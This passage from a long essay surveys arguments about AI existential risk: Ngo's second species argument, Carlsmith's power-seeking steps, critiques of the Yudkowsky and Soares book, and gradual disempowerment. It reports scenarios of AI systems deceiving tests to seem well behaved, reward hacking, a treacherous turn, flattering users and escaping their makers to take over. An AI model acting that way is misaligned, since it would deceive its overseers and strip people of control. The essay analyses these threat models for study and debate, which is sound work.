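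Ngo answered that he was defending Claim 1 and did not want it to depend on a very fast takeoff. But he also told Daniel Filan, in the 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that he expected a noticeable ramp-up to AGI and that it was hard to say whether it would take more than a couple of years. He thought the important comparison was with how quickly governments and the field of machine learning can change direction. The world took decades to pay attention to global warming, and even the coronavirus took months or years to shift people's thinking. A two-year transition would count as a slow takeoff by the usual definition, but it would still be over before most governments had reacted.

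Ngo's argument does not require a single agent either. In the same interview, he said that training works best when it adjusts all the parts of a system together, which he gave as a reason to expect one system. But copying a trained model is easy, so the first AGI would soon become many. He thought this would matter a good deal for how events unfolded but very little for safety, because the copies would be aligned if and only if the first system was. That reasoning is weaker for systems that rival companies build separately, which might have different goals and faults.

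### A worked example

To see how the two claims are related, suppose someone gives Claim 1 a 30 per cent chance and then adds the conditions of Claim 2 one at a time.

| Condition | Chance, given everything above it | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | | 30% |
| It happens in our lifetime | 60% | 18% |
| It happens fast | 50% | 9% |
| It happens through a single dominant agent | 40% | 3.6% |
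| We can steer it | 50% | 1.8% |

None of the added conditions is far-fetched, but together they make Claim 2 less than a tenth as likely as Claim 1. This is easy to miss because a detailed story is usually more vivid than a general claim, which can make it seem more likely.

Suppose researchers show that no single AI system will quickly come to dominate the world in our lifetime, so Claim 2 is false. The effect on Claim 1 depends on what would happen instead. If the same misaligned systems would still take control, only more slowly or in larger numbers, Claim 1 stays at 30 per cent. But worlds with a single dominant system might be unusually dangerous. Suppose such a system had a 5 per cent chance of appearing, with the 3.6 per cent in the table going badly and the other 1.4 per cent going well. Ruling it out leaves Claim 1 true in 26.4 of the remaining 95 percentage points, so its probability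 falls to about 28 per cent.

Most of the 30 per cent comes from scenarios outside the classic case, and that part of the figure needs reasons that the one-argument view does not supply. Claim 1 is broader than Claim 2, but that does not make it likely. A person who believed Claim 1 only because Claim 2 seemed convincing would have no reason to believe it after giving up Claim 2. Adamczewski's demand for new support therefore still applies to anyone who moves from the detailed story to the general claim.

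### Where Ngo's argument stops

Claim 1 contains nothing about goals. History could become mainly the story of AI systems, and turn out badly for people, even if none of the systems had goals. Ngo's premises lead to the same result specifically through autonomous agents with misaligned goals. His argument is therefore narrower than the claim he said he was defending, although it is much broader than the classic case.

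The conclusion to Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* lists dangers that the second species argument leaves out. People might use AI to develop weapons, and more capable AI might give attackers an advantage over defenders in computer security or concentrate economic power in fewer hands. He includes Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario, a gradual loss of human influence, among these structural changes. In 2020 he was inclined to give such arguments little credence until someone had explored them more thoroughly.

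So the one-argument view can treat the classic case and Ngo's version of the gorilla problem as one argument, but it doesn't cover every gradual catastrophe. Ngo's argument depends on misaligned agents, not on how fast they gain control. It covers a population of such agents gaining control over fifty years, but not people losing control over the same period without them.

### The reply that the classic arguments were taken too literally

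Sammy Martin's reply to Garfinkel supports the one-argument view in a different way. Martin thinks the classic arguments are sound in the abstract, but that people were wrong to apply them directly to the real world, a mistake he finds in three places.

The abstract argument about speed is that sufficiently capable AI will make progress very fast. People read this as a prediction that the progress will come suddenly and inside one particular machine. The orthogonality thesis shows that a capable system with terrible goals is possible. To conclude that developers are likely to build one, people also need to know something about how developers make AI and what goals that method produces. Instrumental convergence shows that many goals give a system reason to seek power, but someone still has to explain why actual systems would have such goals.

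In Martin's view, any argument about AI risk needs all three ideas, and none of them is enough. He compares the early arguments to the first stage of a new science. If he is right, the gradual arguments of Christiano and others are later versions of the classic one. That would justify somewhat more confidence in the whole argument, because its basic ideas have held up since the 2000s.

Garfinkel accepted much of this. He said he had never thought the orthogonality or instrumental convergence theses were false, only that they were "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high level of risk, though many presentations had treated them as sufficient. He disagreed about the speed of growth. He pointed out that whether growth will eventually become much faster is an open question in economics, and that the classic arguments rest on a stronger prediction. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson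 both assumed that growth would speed up a great deal, but disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. If the change turns out not to be sudden, extreme or localised, the classic arguments had a false premise rather than being misread.

Garfinkel is right about the history. Yudkowsky's chain-reaction comparison includes a separate case for a gradual acceleration of the whole economy, so he can't have overlooked the difference. Martin's account works better as a proposal for repairing the argument. One can replace the sudden, localised explosion with evidence about how developers train AI and see whether the conclusion still follows.

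### Power-seeking without an explosion

Carlsmith, who called the species comparison far from airtight, carried out a repair of this kind. His 2022 report on power-seeking AI argues for an existential catastrophe by 2070 in six steps:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power.
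2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. In some cases this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

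The list does not require an intelligence explosion or a single system, so a slow takeoff is consistent with it as long as the systems arrive by 2070. Like Ngo's argument, it does require agents with unintended aims.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report that Carlsmith puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent. They also separate two arguments that the classic case runs together. The "Problem of Power-Seeking" is that advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in pursuit of their goals, and that catastrophe could follow. The "Singularity Hypothesis" is that human-level AI will lead to rapid further progress and to systems far more capable than any person. The two are loosely connected, since such rapid progress would be one way to get systems capable enough for their power-seeking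 to be dangerous.

Bales and colleagues describe two other ways AI systems could become powerful, neither of which requires a machine far more intelligent than every human. Software is easy to copy, so there could soon be a very large number of capable systems. If they cooperated, their numbers alone might let them seize a great deal of power. People might also voluntarily give AI systems power because the systems are useful, for example by putting an army's drones under AI control.

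The review also explains how ordinary training can give a system aims that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for good results on a task and adjust it so that it earns more reward. They can reward the wrong thing. Developers who wanted a system to win a boat-racing game rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them without finishing the race. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a suitable reward. Researchers trained another system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in places with no monsters, where they were useless.

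Both examples show that misalignment can occur without a jump in capability. But both systems were weak, and researchers noticed the problem, as defenders of the dependence view would predict. Bales and colleagues give several reasons why people might deploy dangerous systems anyway: some people will not take the risk seriously, companies and governments will compete, and a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only later. The last is a version of the treacherous turn that can happen without an intelligence explosion, though Garfinkel's point about failed early attempts at deception applies to it.

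Some objections weaken one of the two arguments much more than the other. The review cites an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. Good had a similar thought about selfish machines. If Salib is right, an intelligence explosion driven by a machine's own choices becomes less likely, but a system that declines to improve itself could still gather money and resist being switched off. The engineer Eric Drexler raises a more damaging objection, arguing that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. This would undermine the power-seeking argument whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and it would undermine the classic case too.

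The shorter argument is therefore closer to a part of the longer one than to a summary of it. The classic case adds an intelligence explosion and a single winner to the power-seeking argument. Philosophers can state and criticise the power-seeking argument by itself, and it is nearly the same as Ngo's.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

If this is right, the conclusion of the classic case should still follow without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares say they argue for it without one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book for general readers. Reviewers disagree about whether they succeed.

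Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who reviewed the book, summarises its main argument as follows. Superintelligence is possible, and someone will eventually build it. Developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what results, so they cannot give the systems reliable human values. The systems will develop goals of their own, and power is useful for nearly any goal. People get only one chance to get the values right, and they will almost certainly fail and die. This argument is close to Ngo's four premises, except for the single chance and the near certainty of failure.

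The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable, whose makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. It devises a plan to escape their control and eventually takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possibility among many. They write that "It doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough", and say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman machines waiting for the right day.

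In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Clara Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares spend whole chapters of their book on what a superintelligent AI would want and very little space on how it would come about. By her count, they give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction, although she thinks the rest of the book depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence, so it cannot learn from its mistakes. Collier thinks this assumes that present systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects more than one chance. She notes that Yudkowsky read an earlier version of her essay and denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff.

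MacAskill made a similar charge in his review. He complained that the book skips the period between current models and strong superintelligence, when AI could help with alignment.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, says in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED abbreviates the book's title) that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost power. They did this, he says, to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, makes the same point in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing the story as a soft takeoff in which AI stops improving at around human level. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares based the sixteen-hour run on o3, an OpenAI model that had just made a large advance on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.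 Bensinger suggests the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, as a likely future equivalent.

### Two meanings of a jump

In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded to Harms that she had been wrong to say the book relies on an intelligence explosion. She still held that it needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. She pointed out that Sable finds a way to modify itself during training to reason better, which no earlier model in the book could do. It also develops a way of thinking that its makers cannot read.

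Harms and Bensinger are right that the story contains no "explosive aftermath", in Garfinkel's terms. But Collier's revised complaint is about what Garfinkel calls "sudden emergence", which would be a different jump, so the absence of an explosion doesn't answer it. One commenter did answer it, arguing that the step is large but ordinary, because Sable's new abilities come from three technical advances and a single generation of real models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, brought roughly as many. Another participant thought Collier still had a point, since the story includes a sudden gain in ability that makes the tools for supervising Sable stop working, and a more continuous story might not include one.

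A story can contain a jump that the argument behind it does not need. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this reply to MacAskill in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a similar one to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had complained that the book strings together improbable events, such as an AI building biological weapons and blackmailing everyone in its way without the authorities noticing, which makes the whole sequence very unlikely. Mowshowitz answers that any particular story must include many specific events, and that the AI in the book prepares alternatives in case a plan fails. If a system had ten independent plans, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The plans might not be independent, because a failed attempt could alert people and spoil the others. But multiplying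 the probabilities of the events in one story still does not give the probability of the conclusion.

The argument does need the claim that people get only one shot at handling an AI system that can take over the world. Harms compares this to an asteroid detected so late that people can try to deflect it only once. They may know a lot about spacecraft, and their earlier work may be entirely relevant, but if the attempt fails, everyone dies. Similarly, work on weaker AI systems is useful practice, but it doesn't give people a second try at the dangerous one. Harms reads Yudkowsky as saying that current work is relevant but not enough.

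Collier replied that Harms's definition assumed the difficult point, that a superintelligence could take over the world. It isn't obvious that every misaligned superintelligence could. Whether a takeover succeeds depends on the system and on how people, with the help of other AI systems, respond to it. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but still could not take over alone. For example, the biologists she had consulted doubted that an AI could engineer the organisms in takeover scenarios without many rounds of slow experiments.

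The two positions are partly compatible. If a misaligned system could ever win, there will be a first occasion when it could, and Harms is right that nobody gets to repeat it. Gradual progress affects how well prepared people are when it comes. Harms accepts that a long, slow period of adaptation would help, so the remaining disagreement is about how much. Bensinger thinks it would help very little, and compares a soft takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

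### Danger and near certainty

Much of the dispute is about how strong a conclusion the book has to support. Collier said the case was "maybe plausible" without a radical discontinuity, but that she could see no argument that it was certain. In the same discussion, a defender of the book agreed that it does not show disaster is certain, and hoped it would persuade readers that the danger was extreme. This is a large concession given the book's title, but it leaves most of the power-seeking argument intact.

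In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris observes that Yudkowsky and Soares often defend a qualified thesis, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like those available today. At other times they state or imply the unqualified thesis of their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shlegeris is sympathetic to the qualified thesis but thinks that every argument from it to the unqualified one involves a dubious step.

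A sudden jump in capability would close this gap. If superintelligence arrived next month, its makers would have only today's techniques, and the qualified thesis would be enough. If it arrives after ten years of steadily more capable systems, they will have whatever techniques those years produce, and a pessimist has to argue that these will fail too. Bensinger and Harms do argue this, mainly because they think the problem is very hard and the field is not approaching it seriously. They could be correct, but these are judgements about future research and institutions, and a reader can accept everything the book says about goals and power without sharing them.

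MacAskill's later comments on Bensinger's reply show that someone can reject the near certainty and still expect very fast change. Bensinger had thought MacAskill expected AI to speed up AI research only modestly. MacAskill answered that he expects massive acceleration and regards it as the main challenge. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to much larger explosions. Yet he puts the existential risk from AI between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the definition. He found no reason in the book to be confident that no work done before superintelligence would be enough, even with help from AI systems close to human level.

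## The view that humans could lose control gradually without misaligned agents

Ngo's argument, Carlsmith's report and the classic case all depend on AI systems that gain power by pursuing goals of their own. Several writers think people could lose control without any such system. They argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people to run. If AI ended that need, these institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. If they are right, making individual AI systems safe would remove only part of the danger.

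### Getting what we can measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave an early version of this view, which starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but can't rely on trial and error to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he has reached the right answer. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

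Machine learning works by searching through a huge number of strategies for the ones that score well, so Christiano expects it to favour measurable goals even more than institutions already do. People will choose a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as profit as a sign that a company is giving customers something valuable. This works at first, but as the search gets more powerful, the best strategies it finds for raising the score include manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice the problems and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to work out, so they hand that job to AI systems as well, and those systems also follow measurable goals.

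There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

The other half of *What failure looks like* describes a sudden loss of control to AI systems that seek influence. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has reason to perform well. Tests of good behaviour may not remove such a system, since they reward any system that is good at seeming well behaved. The influence-seeking systems are useful for years. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating because they have more to gain from controlling what comes next. This scenario requires misaligned agents and is close to Ngo's argument.

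The whimper scenario requires misaligned systems, though not ones that seek power. A system that raises reported satisfaction when people wanted better lives has a different aim from theirs. Christiano presents both halves of his account as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of making AI systems try to do what their users want. He also says there "isn't a clean line" between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the measure at all. A catastrophe in which every system is intent-aligned would require a different mechanism.

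### Processes that no agent directs

Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, proposed a version of this view in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

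His main story about AI concerns a "production web". Technology companies sell software that can manage a business. Firms work faster when they let it make most of their decisions, so the rest have to do the same or fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, utilities, materials and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they replace nearly all their workers. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so courts that judge companies by consumer welfare find no harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not acting in humanity's long-term interest, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then use up things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

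Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up and governments that demand detailed reports. In the banking version, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind countries with lax ones. Every version ends the same way because each involves competitive pressure to produce more. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that market structure and roles such as producer and consumer explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

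It is less clear that the story contains no misaligned AI. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training has tuned for productive business practices. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, so an AI that served them should have warned the board of the danger. A defender of the view can answer that the board had stopped asking. Regular consultation slows a company down, so each board tells its AI to act first and check in less often, although all the boards would prefer a rule that slowed everyone equally. On this account, the boards failed to bargain and their AI systems followed instructions. Whether the systems count as misaligned depends on whether loyalty means obeying people's instructions or protecting people from the results.

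### Why institutions serve people

The fullest statement of the gradual view is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues. They apply "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

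In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and around 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People therefore do most of the work in the economy, and their spending determines most of what it produces. Farmers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, and customers buy it with money from their own jobs. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work better than people, there may be nothing to move on to. Households would then no longer get most of their money from wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what households want.

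Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI even if nobody wanted humans to lose control as a result. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI.

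Culture, meaning beliefs, customs and art, has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems that create, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers, and could refine it faster than people learn to resist it.

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator depends on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues follow the scholar Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence did much to make governments more responsive. AI could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew.

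In each area, Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford land, energy or food even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

### A state that lives on AI profits

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument about the state. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from company profits. If it treats people so badly that a quarter of them stop working or leave, it loses about 20 units, a fifth of its budget. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government raises 300 units, 15 from people and 285 from taxes on AI profits. If a quarter of the people stop working, it loses less than 4 units, a little over 1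 per cent of its budget. The government's revenue has tripled, but its citizens have lost nearly all their financial leverage over it.

The government could use the new revenue to pay everyone an income. This would protect living standards, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Anyone who could cut off the payments would have power over those who lived on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since people could no longer protect themselves through the economy and would have to rely entirely on the state continuing to act in their interests.

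People could still vote. But a government that wants to ignore an election normally has to worry about strikes, tax revolts and soldiers changing sides, and AI would weaken all these threats.

The nearest real examples are "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a state becomes more independent of its citizens when it needs them less. The comparison supports only part of the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so established institutions can survive a change in how the state is funded. Oil revenue has helped some autocrats stay in power, but humans still ran those states.

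### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may fail to restrain the economy, and public opinion may fail to restrain both, because influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. If AI companies grow rich by replacing workers, they can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more. A state that tries to protect people from harmful AI-made culture must decide what they may see and hear, which gives it more power over what they believe.

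On this view, humans could lose control without any AI system wanting power. A company that opposes regulation, a government that wants the best military technology and a person who enjoys talking to an AI companion may all be acting sensibly by their own standards. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss of control, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

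*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) identifies short-sighted policy as the main cause. An institution that regards human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will keep removing it. Eventually, people retain their votes and formal authority, but automated processes hold the real power. On this account, humans could lose control without malice or a sudden jump in capability. But institutions would have to keep cutting people out after the harm became visible, so Garfinkel's question about why nobody would correct the problem still applies.

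### Many small harms and a trigger

The accumulative path in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* is also gradual, but it ends when a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse in a society already weakened by smaller disruptions.

She illustrates this with the "perfect storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fabricated videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals can use networks of household devices to attack critical infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, mistrust prevents governments from restoring order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier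 problems seemed to threaten human survival by itself. Each began in a particular sector, whereas a superintelligence on the decisive path would reach almost every part of society.

Gradual disempowerment does not require a triggering event and can happen while the electricity stays on and the economy grows. Kasirzadeh worries about institutions that stop working, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that work well but no longer serve people. Evidence for one process may therefore count against the other, since an economy too fragile to survive a blackout could not easily run without human help.

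Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can be global, but not that the damage would be permanent. The world's economy recovered, and a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is unrecoverable.

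Her two paths also omit a case that would fit Ngo's argument, in which many misaligned systems gain control over decades. This would not cause the abrupt event of the decisive path, and it need not cause a series of small disasters followed by a collapse.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing a society that moves gradually towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks they treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out movements against AI, differences in how quickly countries adopt it, and the effect of people's beliefs about it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause before the AI exists, much as customers who expect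 a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

This criticism is slightly unfair to both accounts. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but argue that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. That prediction could be wrong, since mass unemployment might produce a political movement strong enough to restrict automation in several large countries at once. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but a conflict over AI could itself do great damage.

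### A loyal adviser for everyone

Another objection is that people would not need a mass movement if they had good advice. If researchers learn to build AI systems that are wise and loyal to individual people, anyone could ask whether a new way of running a company or a government would eventually leave them powerless, and choose something else if it would. Shareholders do not want to end up dead or penniless, and political leaders do not want to become figureheads, so self-interest might be enough to prevent a gradual loss of control.

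*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay from August 2025, applies this reasoning to the most powerful people. Only a few countries and companies are likely to lead in AI. If they have solved alignment, their leaders will have truthful superintelligent assistants to warn them of a coming catastrophe and help them reach an agreement. Cooperation will also be easier because they will deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate.

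Defenders of the gradual view answer that competition would continue even with good advice. A ruthless group might ask its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while a cautious group asks for the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. If that condition puts the cautious group at any disadvantage, the ruthless group becomes relatively more powerful, even though its people have given up control. Critics reply that the disadvantage could be very small, because the cautious group's AI could compete in the same way as the ruthless group's AI and let people decide only how to use the proceeds.

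Much depends on whether keeping humans in control uses up resources once or slows growth continually. Suppose the groups start with equal resources. If the cautious group gives up a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, it keeps about 47 per cent of the total indefinitely. But if the ruthless group grows by 20 per cent a year and the cautious group by 18 per cent, the cautious group's share falls to about 30 per cent after fifty years and 3 per cent after two hundred. The research needed to build a loyal AI might use up resources only once, but waiting for people to understand and approve each important decision would keep slowing growth. The critics' reply therefore works only if people can safely stop approving each decision.

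Loyal AI advisers might also fail to prevent an arms race. Several countries could each have an excellent AI negotiator and still not reach agreement, because better negotiators may also be better at making threats. A weaker country might reject a complicated treaty for fear of losing power later. It is unclear whether these problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more capable.

Some defenders of this view compare people to monkeys whose forest is next to a growing city. A few humans faithfully represent the monkeys, but other humans earn much more, and companies and governments keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Eventually the monkeys have to sell, even though their representatives never betray them. The analogy is close to the gorilla problem, except that the monkeys have loyal friends on the more capable side. It shows how loyal representatives might not be enough, but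 not that people could lose control without any misaligned agents, because the city is full of humans who don't care about the monkeys.

The objection also assumes that people will ask for good advice and follow it. People who are attached to a belief often prefer advisers who agree with them, and companies can profit by selling them AI that does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person's reliance on an AI adviser mathematically. It measures the person's disempowerment at a given time as:

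disempowerment = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(with adviser)]

Here *V*(alone) is the value the person could have obtained with no adviser, and E[*V*(with adviser)] is the value they can expect given how they and the adviser actually behave. Both are measured by what the person wanted at the start. If someone could have obtained 60 units alone but can expect only 45 with the adviser, their disempowerment is 15. If a good adviser raises the expected value to 80, their disempowerment is −20, so the person has gained.

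Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by ignoring its messages. The paper describes the result as "goals intact and hands tied" and leaves for future work the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants. The model shows how relying on advice can itself reduce control, but it also gives credit to a benevolent adviser, so it supports the objection as long as the adviser is loyal and wise.

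*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. It treats reliance on a model as disempowering if the reliance distorts a person's view of reality, produces value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or leads them to act against their values; deferring to the model is not enough by itself. The study also suggests how effects on individuals could add up. If teams of people and AI express values that people alone would not, but work more efficiently, they could take over important economic and cultural work. Conversations can show whether individuals are being affected, but researchers would need evidence about companies and governments to establish whether those effects add up in this way.

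Researchers do not yet have an agreed way to collect that evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. Without one, it is hard to distinguish a harmful loss of influence from useful delegation. For example, a government that lets AI schedule hospital appointments has handed over some decisions, but few citizens would say they had lost control of the state.

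### Misaligned AI or a few powerful people

The most direct challenge to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate danger comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small number of people holding power. The essay accepts that everyone could lose control even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment, but offers a guess that this is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

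The essay first argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. People with money would still decide which films, books and ideas succeeded. Ordinary citizens might lose their influence over the state, but the essay argues there is no good reason to think that the presidents and chief executives in charge of loyal AI would lose theirs.

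Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical reason to doubt that owning capital is enough to keep power. English landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is a reason to expect established owners to lose power during rapid growth, but since the entrepreneurs were also human, it doesn't show that power would pass to machines.

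*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the view it criticises. In its scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete. Their AI systems do not seek power, but they flatter their users and sometimes spend resources on preferences of their own. Users who hand over more control get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that AI systems have rights or that the long-term future doesn't matter. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Eventually everyone loses influence, although no AI system planned a takeover.

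This scenario differs from the classic case but still requires moderate misalignment, which the essay argues probably wouldn't last. During the years when people were losing influence, millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were mostly faithful, they would help make later systems more faithful. If they were not, they might sabotage the work, which would bring back the usual danger of power-seeking AI. The essay also acknowledges that moderate misalignment could persist, for instance if researchers solve the technical problem but companies choose not to make their systems truthful.

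The challenge works better against the claim that all humans would lose control than against the claim that most would. If a few thousand owners and officials held all the power, nearly everyone would have lost control of their future. The essay also accepts that markets and cultural change could bring this about without anyone attempting a coup, so the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* could be real even if machines never end up in charge. Whether the result is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the few use their power well, and on whether such a catastrophe requires humanity as a whole to lose influence or only most people.

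### Premises, path and outcome

Gradual disempowerment has different premises from Ngo's version of the second species argument. Someone can accept that AI will remove the need for human labour and consent, and that institutions will then stop serving people, without accepting that AI systems will be autonomous agents with misaligned goals. Someone else might expect such agents to seize power, but think governments would protect people's incomes and votes until then. Neither argument is therefore a special case of the other. Both fit the simpler comparison with gorillas, which doesn't specify how greater ability leads to control.

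An argument can have distinct premises and still add little to the total estimated risk. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. If the essay is right that scenarios in which everyone loses control despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely, they would add only about 2 percentage points. Someone who expects human control to be a continuing disadvantage would add more.

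The paths also differ, and not only in speed. In a takeover, however slow, some AI systems act against what people want in order to gain power. In gradual disempowerment, people may approve every step. Even if they approved them all within two years, this would not be a takeover by misaligned agents.

The outcomes are harder to tell apart. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Gorillas are in much the same position, and a misaligned AI that kept people alive could leave them in it too. Kasirzadeh's collapse is different because it might leave no human or machine in control, so it could be an existential catastrophe without a second species.

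## The view that AI should not be compared to a species

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems that act as rivals to people, yet even its defenders compare people to cattle or to monkeys beside a city. Other writers think that comparing AI to a species is misleading. The best known are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". If they are right, the gorilla problem rests on a bad analogy, but it is less clear what would follow for the classic case.

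### A tool rather than a rival

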